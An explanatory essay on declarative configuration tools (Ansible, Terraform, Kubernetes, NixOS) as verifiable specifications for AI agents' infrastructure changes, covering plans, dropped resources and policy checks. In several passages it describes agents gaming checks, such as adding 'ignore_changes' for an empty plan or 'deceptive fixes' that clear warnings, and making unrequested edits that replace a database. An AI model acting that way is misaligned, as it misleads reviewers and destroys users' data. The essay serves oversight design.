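# Declarative desired-state configuration as a specification of what an AI agent should change

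## Describing the result instead of the steps

In declarative configuration, a person describes the state a computer system should be in, and a program works out and makes the changes needed to reach it. System administrators have used this approach since the 1990s, and Ansible, Terraform, Kubernetes and Nix are among its best-known tools today. The alternative is to give the computer the steps, either by typing commands one by one or by saving them in a shell script, a text file of commands that the computer runs in order.

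AI agents can work through steps or describe the result. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents four prototypes built to manage virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. One wrote shell scripts, one wrote Python programs, one clicked through the web portal, and one wrote Terraform configurations, which describe the machines that should exist.

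An agent asked to set up a web server through a shell will typically check which operating system the machine runs, install the software, write a configuration file, start the server and perhaps fetch a page to test it. Each command takes effect immediately, with all the permissions of the agent's account. Afterwards there is a changed machine and a log of commands, but the only description of the intended result is the user's request. That is usually a sentence or two of English, which is too imprecise for an ordinary program to compare with the contents of a disk.

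Many safeguards for agents are prohibitions, such as rules against deleting files outside a certain directory, reading private keys, or opening new ports to the internet. These rules are useful, and software can enforce many of them, but they cannot show that the agent fulfilled the request. An agent that does nothing breaks none of them, and neither does one that installs the requested web server but sets the wrong port. A positive specification states what the change must bring about, so an agent that does nothing fails it. However, an agent could set up the web server exactly as specified, delete a database along the way, and still pass, unless the specification also covered what must stay unchanged.

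### One change, written twice

Take a small, ordinary request: install the web server nginx, give it a configuration file that makes it listen on port 8080, and keep it running. On a machine with Debian Linux, a three-line shell script might read:

```
apt-get install -y nginx
echo 'server { listen 8080; }' >> /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
systemctl restart nginx
```

The two arrows in the `echo` line append text to the end of the file. The script works on a fresh machine, but a second run appends the same block again, which nginx accepts with a warning. If a colleague had already put a block for port 9090 in the file, nginx would listen on both ports. On a Red Hat machine, which has no `apt-get`, the installation fails and the shell still runs the other two lines.

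Each of these outcomes depends on the machine's state beforehand. In *Testable System Administration*, Mark Burgess, the physicist who wrote CFEngine, an early declarative tool, compared the problem to navigation. A driver gives a GPS the destination rather than the starting point, because a closed road may force a new route at any point. A procedure that assumes a particular starting state breaks at the smallest unexpected change, and when a machine has failed, its administrator generally doesn't know what state it is in.

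The same request as a declaration, in Ansible's notation:

```
- hosts: webservers
  become: true
  tasks:
    - name: nginx is present
      ansible.builtin.package:
        name: nginx
        state: present
    - name: the configuration file has this content
      ansible.builtin.copy:
        dest: /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf
        content: "server { listen 8080; }\n"
    - name: nginx is running
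      ansible.builtin.service:
        name: nginx
        state: started
```

The opening lines select the machines and grant administrator rights. The rest describes three results: the package is installed, the file contains exactly the given text, and the service is running. If the file already has exactly this content, Ansible leaves it alone. Otherwise, it replaces the whole file, including the colleague's block for port 9090. The colleague may not have wanted this, but the result no longer depends on what was in the file before.

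The declaration also has a flaw that the script lacks. On Debian, installing the nginx package starts nginx before the new file exists. When Ansible reaches the last entry, it finds the service already running and does nothing, so the running process never reads the new file and nobody can reach port 8080. Practitioners fix this with a handler, an extra entry that restarts the service whenever the file changes. Without the handler, all three descriptions were true of the machine, but the user still did not have what they asked for because none of them said that nginx should answer on port 8080.

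### The parts of a declarative tool

A declaration is a text that describes the condition a system should be in, called the desired state. The actual state is the condition the system is in when a program reads it. A resource is a managed thing with named properties. The three resources in the example are the package, the file and the service. The engine is the program that compares the desired state with the actual state and makes the changes.

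Kanies, who created the configuration tool Puppet, describes how its engine retrieves a resource's current state, compares it with the desired state, and fixes any discrepancy. His example is the file that holds a machine's welcome message. Puppet checks the file's content and access permissions, and corrects whichever is wrong. If there is a directory where the file belongs, Puppet backs up the files in it, removes the directory and puts the right file in its place, even if the declaration's author never thought of that case.

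The code for installing a package on Debian or Red Hat sits outside the engine, in a provider (called a module in Ansible), which reads and changes one kind of resource. Puppet's early versions mixed the definition of a resource with the code that managed it, and Kanies recounts that this became unworkable as the number of systems grew. Puppet came to support more than 30 kinds of package management. With providers, "nginx is present" can stay the same text across operating systems, as long as the package has the same name on each. The engine then relies on the provider's code to determine whether "nginx is present" is true.

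Some engines can produce a plan, a list of the changes they will make, before they make them. Ansible's check mode is similar and reports changes without making them. The system may change again after the engine finishes. For example, an administrator might set the port to 9090 by hand during an outage and forget about it. A difference that arises after someone applies the declaration is called drift.

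An operation is idempotent if running it a second time in a row changes nothing and does not fail. It is convergent if it reaches the desired state from any permitted starting state, perhaps after several runs. Declarative notation does not guarantee either property. According to Ansible's documentation, most modules check whether the desired state already holds and stop if it does, but not all modules or playbooks behave this way. The documentation advises users who are unsure to test in a sandbox first.

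In practice the tools mix imperative and declarative styles, and *μPuppet* (Fu, Perera and colleagues, 2016) places them on a spectrum between the two. Ansible, Chef and CFEngine leave the order of the tasks to the configuration's author, which is an imperative trait, while Puppet works out most of the order itself. Nearly all of them also allow ordinary shell commands inside a declaration, which bring back the old problems. In a set of slides, *Cfengine some facts*, Burgess complained that many of CFEngine's own users embedded shell commands because they saw no better way.

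### Four tools and where they came from

Ansible manages existing machines, usually over a remote login. Its declarations are called playbooks. When someone runs a playbook, Ansible works through its tasks from top to bottom on every selected machine, prints a summary and stops. In the nginx example, "running" therefore means running when Ansible checked. If nginx crashes an hour later, Ansible will restart it only when someone runs the playbook again.

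Terraform mostly manages the virtual machines themselves and the infrastructure around them, such as networks, load balancers and domain names. For the nginx example, it would create the server and the firewall rule that lets traffic reach port 8080. It too runs on command, but according to HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?*, it first uses the user's configuration to produce a plan of what it will create, update or destroy, then applies the plan once the user approves. Terraform also records the real resources it manages in a state file, which it uses to determine which changes to make.

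Kubernetes runs containers, which are programs bundled with the files they need, across a group of machines called a cluster. Many small programs called controllers continually compare the cluster's actual state with the desired state and correct any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens them to a thermostat. If a declaration calls for three copies of an nginx container and one crashes, a controller detects that only two are running and arranges for another. The cluster may never reach a stable state, which the documentation treats as normal as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

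NixOS is a Linux system that uses the Nix package manager to build a whole machine, including the kernel, applications and configuration files, from one description. The user edits the description and runs a single command, and Nix builds a new configuration beside the old one. Every package or file it builds goes into a directory whose name includes a cryptographic hash of everything that went into the build, so changing an input creates a new directory and overwrites nothing. According to NixOS's *How Nix Works*, a machine that loses power halfway through an upgrade will start in either the old or the new configuration, and earlier configurations remain available in the boot menu. This guarantee doesn't cover mutable data such as the contents of `/var`, where many programs, including databases, keep their working files.

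Nix builds systems anew because Dolstra and Hemel disagree with the tradition that CFEngine began. In *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, they call CFEngine declarative but stateful, meaning that its actions transform whatever state the machine is in. They attribute the unreliability of operating-system upgrades to the same cause, since an upgrade starts from a poorly defined state and often ends in one, whereas a fresh installation starts from a known state. Burgess opposed rebuilding, which he compared to demolishing a building to change a lightbulb. Nix partly answers that objection by reusing whatever has not changed. Dolstra and Hemel's example system, a laptop with a full graphical desktop, took up 656 MiB. Most changes to it rebuilt only a few kilobytes of configuration files and scripts, though a change to the C library, on which every other package depends, could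 take up the full 656 MiB again.

Burgess introduced CFEngine at Oslo in 1993 as a common interface to different kinds of machine, one that would document the desired state instead of the procedure for changing it. Burgess (1998), in *Computer Immunology*, described its "converging semantics": the user describes what the system should look like, and CFEngine becomes inert once the system is in that state. Kanies, who had worked mostly in CFEngine, wrote the first prototype of Puppet in the summer of 2004, and that November Dolstra, de Jonge and Visser (2004) presented their package manager in *Nix*. Chef, which uses Ruby for its declarations, followed in 2009, according to DevOps Bootcamp's *Lesson 17*. Michael DeHaan created Ansible in 2012, partly in reaction to the complexity of the older tools, according to Nordic APIs' *The Present and Future of Configuration Management*. In 2011, the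 day after Amazon introduced a declarative service for its own cloud, Mitchell Hashimoto wrote a blog post calling for an open-source version that would work with any cloud. Nobody built one, and HashiCorp released its own, Terraform, in July 2014. Hardly anyone downloaded it for a year and a half, Hashimoto recalls in *The Story of HashiCorp Terraform with Mitchell Hashimoto*. Google launched Kubernetes that same summer. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, written by its engineers, traces its loop of comparing and correcting to two earlier systems inside the company. The paper explains that the loop survives failures well because a controller acts on what it observes, so after a crash it looks at the cluster again and picks up where it left off.

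### The question for AI agents

People built declarative configuration tools for human administrators, and some of their reasons apply directly to agents. Portland State University's course page *Ansible* tells students that configuring a server by hand works exactly once, that no colleague can review it, and that it does not survive a rebuild of the machine. An agent that configures a server by issuing commands creates much the same problem, because even with a complete log, a reviewer has to work out the intended result from the steps.

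A declaration may also make the agent's own task easier. Yang and colleagues asked their prototypes to convert a virtual machine from Azure's "standard" type to its "spot" type, which Azure permits only by destroying the machine and creating a new one. The shell agent had to save an image of the machine, destroy it and build another from the image, but it failed to save the image. In Terraform, the same change is an edit to one property, and Terraform handles the destruction and re-creation. This also means that an edit to one property can destroy a machine. The Terraform agent did badly at reporting on the condition of running machines, because a Terraform configuration describes what infrastructure should exist and contains little about how it is performing.

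A shell script is a procedure, so checking whether it worked requires a separate test of the result. A declaration already describes the result, precisely enough for a program to compare it with the machine before the change, after it and a month later. But the machine can match the declaration even when the declaration doesn't match the request. If the agent misreads the user and writes port 8008, the engine will set up port 8008 and every comparison will succeed. Someone still has to read the declaration and check that it describes what they asked for. That should be easier with three resources than with a transcript of forty commands, though the nginx example shows that a plausible declaration can fail to serve the purpose of the request.

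The first question is whether AI agents should write declarations instead of shell scripts, given how well they write declarations and how much of their work fits that form. The second is what declarations would let people verify about an agent's changes that they could not verify before.

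## What a declaration says and what it leaves out

A declaration can serve as a test that every possible state of a system either passes or fails. Logicians call such a test a predicate. If D is the predicate for the nginx declaration and s is a state of one of the web servers, D(s) is true when three conditions hold:

```
D(s):  the package nginx is present in s
  and  /etc/nginx/conf.d/site.conf contains exactly "server { listen 8080; }" in s
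  and  the service nginx is running in s
```

A change that takes the machine from state s to state s′ succeeds if the declaration D is true of s′. The test doesn't depend on the starting state or the steps taken, so the same D can test the result of an Ansible run, a shell script or an agent's session at the command line.

The text does not always determine D by itself. Puppet uses facts about each machine, such as its operating system, to compile its declarations into a catalog for that machine, which lists resources and their properties. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the same text requires the package `ssh` on a Debian machine and `openssh-server` on a Red Hat machine. To find out what the text requires of a particular server, one has to look at its catalog.

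### What a full specification would add

D alone permits some drastic solutions. An agent could erase the machine, install a fresh operating system, add nginx and its configuration file, and D would be true. A full specification has two more parts. One is P, the set of permitted starting states. The other is a frame condition F, which compares the states before and after the change and requires certain things to stay the same:

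```
For every starting state s that satisfies P,
the change ends in a state s′ such that D(s′) and F(s, s′).
```

For the nginx request, P might require a working connection to the package repository and no other program on port 8080. F is harder to write. "Nothing else changes" is too strict, because installing nginx also installs the libraries it needs, updates the package manager's database and writes to log files. A usable F would list either everything the change may touch or everything it must preserve, such as other sites' configuration files, user accounts and databases. A list of things to preserve is shorter, but it doesn't protect anything its author forgot to include.

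Terraform lets users specify some of this. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, Terraform evaluates a precondition before it creates a resource and stops if the condition is false. HashiCorp's example requires the disk image for a new server to suit x86_64 processors. A postcondition adds to D, for example by requiring the server's main disk to be encrypted. Terraform checks this after creating the server, and if the disk isn't encrypted, it makes no changes to the resources that depend on that server. The nearest thing to a frame condition is `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the resource but doesn't prevent other changes to it.

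Most declarations contain neither P nor F. What happens to everything outside D then depends on the tool's own convention.

### Four conventions for unmentioned resources

When a task is deleted from a playbook, Ansible leaves whatever the task created in place. Red Hat's *Ansible vs. Terraform* describes Ansible as largely stateless, meaning that it keeps no lasting file of what it manages and queries the machine directly before making a change. It therefore cannot detect that a task in yesterday's playbook is missing from today's. To remove something, the author must declare it absent with `state: absent`. In *[Best Practices] Deprovisioning Resources*, a thread on Ansible's forum, a user asks whether people keep such entries in their playbooks forever, take them out after one run, or clean up by hand. In *How to propagate changes to previously-applied tasks*, Martin (2015) raised a similar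 problem with a scheduled job named "My Cron version 1.0". Ansible finds scheduled jobs by name, so if the author renames the job in the playbook, the next run adds a second job and the old one keeps running.

Ansible's modules for network equipment follow a different convention and offer a choice of states, which Ansible's *Network Resource Modules* defines. With `merged`, Ansible adds the text to the device's configuration. With `overridden`, it makes the device's configuration for that kind of resource match the text, and Ansible's documentation warns that this can cut off the user's own access to the device. Ansible's *Deep dive on VLANS resource modules for network automation* demonstrates `overridden` on a switch with several VLANs, which are separate networks on shared hardware. The playbook listed VLANs 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the run removed VLAN 100, which someone had added by hand.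 VLAN 1, the switch's default, stayed even though it was not listed either.

Terraform deletes a resource that is in its state record but no longer in the configuration. It leaves alone resources that appear in neither, such as a server that a colleague created through the cloud provider's website. Cisco's *Understanding Removal of Resources with Terraform* presents taking an object out of the configuration as the normal way to remove it, so the object's absence serves as the instruction to delete it.

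Kubernetes treats the omission of a whole object, its term for a resource, differently from the omission of a field inside one. The usual command, `kubectl apply`, creates and updates the objects in a set of files and leaves all others in place. *Truly declarative Kubernetes resource management*, a blog post, gives the example of renaming a file server from `test-file-server` to `file-server` and applying the files again, which leaves both running. The `--prune` option makes kubectl delete objects that it applied earlier and no longer finds in the files. It has two versions, both still in alpha. Kubernetes recommends deleting objects by hand instead, because a separate command is more explicit about what it deletes. It also warns that pruning from a subdirectory can delete objects whose files are elsewhere.

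Leaving a line out of an object's file can delete a setting. When kubectl applies a file, it stores a copy on the object. The next time it applies a file, it clears any field that is in the copy but missing from the new file, and keeps the current value of any field that is in neither. In Kubernetes' example, a file for a Deployment, an object that keeps a number of identical containers running, includes the line `minReadySeconds: 5`. Someone then sets the number of containers to 2 with a direct command. When the author deletes the `minReadySeconds` line and applies the file again, that setting disappears, but the number of containers stays at 2 because the file never specified it.

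NixOS derives the managed part of the machine from the whole declaration. Dolstra and Hemel build it with pure functions, whose results depend only on their specified inputs, so a service missing from the declaration is also missing from the new system. According to NixOS's *Unit handling*, when the machine switches to the new system, NixOS looks there for each running service's unit file, which tells Linux how to run the service. If the file is missing, NixOS stops the service unless a setting on the service prevents this. With the option `mutableUsers` set to false, NixOS also makes the machine's user accounts match the declaration, removing any user whose entry disappears. Data in `/var` stays because the declaration doesn't cover it.

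How much a tool leaves unchanged also depends on how much each resource covers. Ansible's `copy` module manages whole files, so the nginx playbook leaves neighboring files alone but deletes the colleague's block for port 9090 from the file it manages.

### Who owns a field

In a newer method called server-side apply, the cluster itself merges the new text with the existing object and records who manages each field. According to *KEP-555*, the Kubernetes design document for apply, the aim is to let users and systems determine an object's desired state together. For instance, an autoscaler may adjust the number of copies while a person manages everything else.

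According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, everyone who applies a file is identified by a name, called the field manager. If a manager tries to change a field that another manager owns, the cluster rejects the request. The manager can then force the change and take over the field, leave the field out of its file, or adopt the existing value and become a co-owner. The file only has to include the fields its author wants to specify. An agent can therefore submit a short file that sets one property, and the cluster will report a conflict if someone else is relying on a different value.

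Field ownership works as a limited frame condition against accidents. An agent can override it with the option `--force-conflicts`, and an ordinary update, unlike an apply, never fails because of a conflict. The protection also requires each manager to have a different name. kubectl uses the name `kubectl` by default, so if an agent and a colleague both keep the default, the cluster treats them as one manager. If the colleague applies a file with a memory limit and the agent then applies a version without it, the cluster will remove the limit, because it treats the omission as a change by the manager that set it.

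If no other manager owns an omitted field, Kubernetes deletes it or resets it to its default. A Deployment's default number of copies is 1. An agent that drops the line `replicas: 3` from its files can therefore shut down two of the three copies, while one that drops the whole Deployment normally leaves all three running.

### An agent shortens a file

Suppose a file describes a web server and a database. A user asks an agent to change the web server's port and tidy up the file. The agent's new version omits the lines for the database, and the user applies it.

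| Tool | The database | Its data | If someone restores the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | Keeps running, but Ansible no longer checks it | Stays | Ansible checks it again |
| Terraform | Terraform destroys it | Lost, apart from any backups | Terraform creates a new, empty database |
| Kubernetes | Keeps running, unless pruning is on | Stays; with pruning, depends on the storage settings | Kubernetes updates the existing object, or creates a new one after pruning |
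| NixOS | NixOS stops it | Stays in `/var` | NixOS starts it again |

Ansible's outcome looks harmless, but if the team later rebuilds the machine from the playbook, the new machine will have no database.

In all four rows the final state satisfies the shortened declaration. Removing a condition weakens the predicate, so every state that satisfied the old D also satisfies the new one, as do many others, including those without a database. Comparing the machine with the new text will not reveal the loss. Someone has to compare the new text with the old one or read the plan, which in Terraform would list the destruction.

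Omission is an especially dangerous error for a language model because a model that rewrites a whole file has to reproduce every line that should stay. A reviewer can see a wrong port number, but a file with a missing block looks complete. Models also sometimes abbreviate long files with a comment such as `# other resources unchanged`. A person understands this, but Terraform ignores comments, so it would plan to destroy all the omitted resources.

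Deleting a database in a shell script takes a command, which a filter can search for. Terraform deletes a database when its block is missing from the configuration, so there is no delete command for a filter to find. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting doesn't help if an agent omits the block, because the setting is inside it. HashiCorp confirms that Terraform will destroy the resource in this case. A lock enforced by the cloud service, such as Amazon's deletion protection for databases, still works because it doesn't depend on the file.

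`terraform validate` catches a missing block only if something else in the configuration refers to it. If the database's block is missing, for example, validation fails if the web server's block uses the database's address. But HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* describes deleting a resource on purpose by deleting its block, using `terraform validate` to find the remaining references, deleting those too, and applying the change. An agent that loses the block by accident and then removes references until the error goes away has followed the same procedure.

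Omission can be even worse when a text lists what to delete. Ansible's module for the network interfaces of Cisco devices has a state called `deleted`, which removes settings such as IP addresses from the listed interfaces. If the list is missing, the module removes those settings from every interface, according to Ansible's *cisco.ios.ios_l3_interfaces*.

A team can guard against much of this by having agents submit small edits instead of whole files, and by rejecting any change that drops a resource without explicitly stating the removal. Terraform's `removed` block can state it, and can also make Terraform stop managing a resource without destroying it. Terraform doesn't require the block, so the team would need a separate check to enforce the rule.

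### Defaults and ignored properties

D may cover less than a reader assumes, even for a resource that the text mentions. Kubernetes' example file for an nginx Deployment doesn't specify the number of copies, the rollout strategy or the restart policy. The cluster fills in these values and several others when someone creates the object. They become part of the actual state, but they are not conditions in D. If a colleague later sets the number of copies to zero with a direct command, nginx stops running, but the object still matches its file.

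Defaults can also depend on each other. KEP-555 lists "complex and confusing defaulting behavior" among the problems with the older kind of apply. It gives the example of an image tagged `latest`, for which Kubernetes by default checks the image registry each time a container starts and downloads the image if it has no current copy. Kubernetes' documentation describes a case in which apply fails. An author creates a Deployment without a rollout strategy, so the cluster sets it to `RollingUpdate`, which replaces the copies gradually, and adds limits on how many it may replace at once. Later the author changes the strategy to `Recreate`, which stops all the copies before starting new ones. The old limits are still in the object and are invalid with `Recreate`, so the cluster rejects the change. The documentation advises authors to specify the strategy from the start, even if they want the default.

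Terraform's providers fill in values too, such as the public address of a new server. The configuration usually can't specify such a value in advance, but a postcondition can constrain it. One of HashiCorp's examples requires the address not to be empty.

Authors can also deliberately remove conditions from D. With `ignore_changes = [tags]`, Terraform sets a resource's tags (labels for sorting and billing) when it creates the resource and ignores them in later updates. HashiCorp intends this for properties that another program manages. With `ignore_changes = all`, Terraform can create and destroy the resource but never updates it, so once the resource exists, D requires only that it continue to exist. The text may still contain an encryption setting and a firewall rule, and a reviewer who overlooks the `ignore_changes` line will think that Terraform enforces them. An agent told to remove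 a recurring difference could add this line and get an empty plan without fixing anything.

In Puppet, a condition can disappear by accident. Fu and colleagues show a file resource whose `checksum` property takes its value from a variable that is assigned further down in the code. Puppet treats the variable as undefined and, by default, leaves the property out of the catalog without raising an error. A strict mode raises one instead.

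### What schemas catch before anything runs

A schema lists the properties that a kind of resource may have and the values each may take. With a schema, a program can catch a misspelled property, a word in place of a number or a missing required field without touching the system. Kubernetes rejects a request that would not produce a valid object. Puppet refuses to compile code that declares the same resource twice, which rules out one simple kind of contradiction. Ansible modules check most of their settings only when they run, so a misspelled value in the tenth task may come to light after nine tasks have already changed the machine.

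A schema can check only the structure it describes. In the Ansible version of the nginx example, the port number is inside a piece of text that Ansible copies into a file, so Ansible would accept port 80800, although the highest port number is 65535. NixOS would reject 80800 because it has a separate option for nginx's port, with a type that admits only valid port numbers, but both tools would accept 8008 when 8080 was intended.

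Crossplane, a project that extends Kubernetes' approach to databases and other cloud services, argues that this uniform structure suits agents well. An agent can look up which types of resource exist, write the desired state under `spec` and read the actual state under `status`, through one interface. Crossplane has an interest in this argument and gives no measurements to support it. Still, error messages that name the faulty field should at least help an agent correct its own text. They won't help it notice that it has dropped a resource, because the file is still valid without it.

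### Results that are hard to declare

A running process has loaded its new configuration file only if it started, or reread the file, after the file changed. "The file has this content" and "the service is running" can both be true while the process still uses the old settings, as happened in the nginx example. NixOS handles much of the problem by comparing the old and new unit files when it switches to a new system, and it normally stops and restarts any service whose unit file has changed. A change in a separate configuration file causes a restart only if the service's author has linked that file to the unit, for instance with the `restartTriggers` option. Authors can also exempt a service from restarts, in which case the old process keeps running with the old settings.

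Whether data survives a change depends on both the old state and the new one, so this requirement belongs in F, and D cannot express it. Crossplane's example declaration for a database specifies the engine `postgres` and 100 gigabytes of storage. A new, empty database satisfies this as well as one with ten years of customer records. Terraform can replace one with the other when an author changes a property that the cloud provider cannot update in place, because by default it destroys the old object and creates a new one. `prevent_destroy` does help here, since the resource block that contains it is still in the configuration. NixOS leaves `/var` alone, and the NixOS paper notes that copying a configuration to another machine reproduces the system but not this data.

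Logging in depends on several resources and on things outside the machine. A NixOS configuration can declare that the user `alice` exists and belongs to the group that may run commands as administrator. By default, however, the account has no password, so Alice can't log in by any method that requires one. Declaring an SSH key would let her log in remotely if she has the matching private key, the SSH service is running and no firewall blocks the connection. *WIP*, a draft change by bram.buijs to a Dutch government NixOS configuration, makes fully declarative accounts optional because they require every user who logs in to have a password hash in place first, which risks locking people out. An engine could confirm every account even though the administrators can't log in. To find out whether Alice can log in, someone has to try it from another machine, preferably while an administrator still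 has a session open.

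## Comparing desired with actual state: the plan

The command `terraform plan` prints the differences between the configuration and the real system before Terraform changes anything. A person who has to approve an agent's work can therefore check its effects beforehand, and so can a program.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform first loads the configuration and then the state record, which links each resource in the configuration to a real object. In HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, for example, the record links a resource named `foo` to the Amazon virtual machine `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes of Terraform had no record and tagged the cloud objects instead, but not every resource or cloud supports tags. The record also stores which resources depend on which. If someone removes the blocks for a server and its network from the configuration, Terraform can still work out from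 the record that it must delete the server first.

Next, Terraform has the provider read the current properties of every recorded resource. *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a HashiCorp design document, calls this a best effort because some properties are write-only and a cloud service may have new features that the provider can't query. The provider keeps the recorded value if the cloud returns the same setting in another format, but if the meaning has changed, it returns the new value and Terraform treats the difference as drift.

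Terraform then compares the desired and actual states property by property. If the configuration gives a value, Terraform uses it as the desired value. If it doesn't and the provider is allowed to choose one, Terraform normally keeps the current value. If a value doesn't exist yet, such as the address of a server that the cloud hasn't created, the provider marks it as unknown.

Terraform then labels each resource "create" if it is only in the text, "delete" if it is only in the record, and "update" or "replace" if it is in both but a property differs. It prints this plan for people to read. With the option `-out`, it also saves the plan to a file, which another command can convert to JSON, a standard text format for data.

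### A plan that replaces a database

Suppose a shop runs a web server and a database on Amazon's cloud. A user asks an agent for a larger web server. The agent changes the server's type and, while it is editing the file, also turns on encryption for the database's storage. Slightly shortened, the plan looks like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
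      ~ address           = "shop.example.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.medium"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

`~` marks a change in place, and `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the object and then create a new one. The comment `forces replacement` marks the property responsible. In the last line, the replacement counts once under "add" and once under "destroy". The agent changed only one harmless-looking line in the configuration, `storage_encrypted = true`, but the new database would be empty as well as encrypted.

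A user on HashiCorp's forum described this problem in the thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. The user wanted to encrypt an existing database, but Terraform refused to continue because the database was protected with `prevent_destroy`. In a British government guide, *howto convert an unencrypted rds instance to be encrypted*, engineers first copy the data to an encrypted snapshot and then recreate the database from it. According to the guide, the plan for the first stage should show only new snapshots and one change to the database, which turns off its deletion protection, so an engineer who sees anything else knows to stop.

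### Running rules on the plan

In JSON, the entry for the database looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.shop",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "storage_encrypted": false },
    "after": { "storage_encrypted": true },
    "after_unknown": { "address": true },
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
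}
```

Because the plan is data, a program can test it against rules. Many teams use Open Policy Agent for this, a free program with its own rule language, Rego. A rule that no database may be deleted takes a few lines:

```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
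}
```

Open Policy Agent checks each planned change. The web server has a different type, so the rule skips it. The database has the right type and its actions include `delete`, so Open Policy Agent returns "aws_db_instance.shop would be deleted", and the team's deployment system can reject the plan. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, replacements appear as two actions so that a search for "delete" finds both replacements and plain deletions. A rule that matched only the exact list `["delete"]` would have allowed this plan.

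The rule is a small frame condition, since it requires existing databases to survive the change. Because the user asked for a larger web server, a stricter rule could allow an update to `aws_instance.web` and reject every other change. That rule would block the encryption edit even if nobody had thought to protect databases.

Rules can also give changes different weights. In Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing*, each type of change has a score, and a plan qualifies for automatic approval only if its total is below 30. Creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand adds 10 points, and deleting one adds 100. A plan that creates two groups therefore passes, but a plan that deletes one needs a person's approval. Any change to access permissions in Amazon's cloud also needs a person's approval, whatever the plan's score.

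Rules can test for wanted effects as well. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) tested AI-written Terraform on 186 tasks, each with Rego rules that express the intent of the request. Each configuration had to pass `terraform validate`, then produce a plan, then satisfy the rules. Some configurations still failed the rules after the models had revised them. Of these failures, 79% were solvable once the models could read the rules. The models had lacked information about what the rules required in those cases, so a team that uses such rules should probably show them to its agents.

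The rules themselves can be wrong, especially if a model writes them. *ARPaCCino* (2025) presents an AI system that turns English policies into Rego. Its demonstration policy allows only virtual machines with four cores, but the generated rule checks only the top level of the configuration. Terraform lists resources from modules, which are reusable parts of a configuration, in a separate branch, so the rule would miss a 64-core machine inside a module. The database rule above has a similar gap. It would miss Amazon's Aurora databases, which have a different type, `aws_rds_cluster`, and databases installed on ordinary virtual machines, which have no type of their own.

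A plan also can't show whether a change achieves its purpose. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined repairs that language models made to insecure Terraform code. Of these repairs, 83.3% removed the targeted warning, but only 39.6% produced a successful plan, so a team that required a plan would have rejected more than half of the apparent successes. Deceptive fixes, which clear the warning without fixing the underlying problem, passed both tests. *TerraProbe* recommends comparing the plan with one from before the repair and having someone review the security intent.

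### Dry runs in Ansible, Kubernetes and Nix

In Ansible's check mode, modules that support it report the changes they would have made, and diff mode adds the text before and after. In the nginx example, using both modes would show the colleague's block for port 9090 being removed from the file. But Ansible's *Validating tasks* explains that modules that don't support check mode do nothing and report nothing, so an empty report may only mean that Ansible skipped the task. Nokia's *User Guide* warns against trusting check mode blindly with Nokia's own Ansible modules, because few of those modules support it.

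Shell commands are the main gap in check mode. According to Ansible, a command is arbitrary and "cannot be subject to the check mode semantics". The playbook author can name a file that the command creates or removes, and Ansible then predicts a change based on whether that file exists. Ansible's *Enable check_mode in command module* confirms that check mode skips a command if no such file is named.

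Check mode also has trouble with tasks that depend on the results of earlier ones, and may produce no output for them. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* runs a playbook that installs the Apache web server and starts it. Apache isn't on the machine during the dry run, so Ansible can only assume that the service will exist when the start task runs.

A dry run of an agent's playbook can change the machine, because Ansible runs tasks marked `check_mode: false` even during a check. The setting has legitimate uses, such as letting a harmless command collect information that later tasks need, but a reviewer should still search the playbook for it before starting a dry run.

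In Kubernetes, `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` has the cluster process a request almost as it would a real one. The cluster checks permissions, fills in defaults and applies its own admission rules, but doesn't store the result. The dry run accurately predicts the object that would be stored, and `kubectl diff` uses the same method to show how each object would differ from the current one.

The dry run doesn't predict what the controllers will do with the object. If a Deployment sets a memory request of 64 gigabytes per container and no machine in the cluster has that much, the dry run succeeds but the containers never start. A new container image appears in the diff as one changed line, although the controller will replace every running copy. Objects that are missing from the files don't appear unless the user turns on pruning.

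The command `nixos-rebuild build` builds the new NixOS system without switching to it, so a misspelled option or a package that fails to compile can't affect the running machine. The build produces the actual files the machine would use, rather than a prediction of them, and an administrator can compare them with the current ones. The command `nixos-rebuild dry-activate` also lists the services that would stop or restart, though the list may be incomplete, according to its manual. Building the system doesn't test how the new programs will handle existing data. For example, a new major version of the database PostgreSQL will build but then fail to start on the old version's files in `/var`.

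### Why a shell script has no plan

Consider a script that shuts down unused servers:

```
for id in $(cat unused-servers.txt); do
  aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids "$id"
done
```

The servers that a script shuts down can depend on a file that an earlier line of the script writes. A shell command can start any program with any input, so there is no general way to list a script's effects without running it.

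Some commands have a simulation option. `apt-get --simulate` lists the packages it would install, while the `--dry-run` option of Amazon's command above only checks whether the user has permission. Simulating each command separately doesn't produce a plan for the whole script, because each simulation runs without the changes that earlier commands would have made. Terraform handles this by passing planned values from one resource to the next, with placeholders for unknown values.

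One can also run a script on a disposable copy of the machine and compare the disk before and after to see which files changed. But if the script calls a cloud service, the call either has real consequences or has to be blocked, and if it is blocked, the test doesn't cover its effects.

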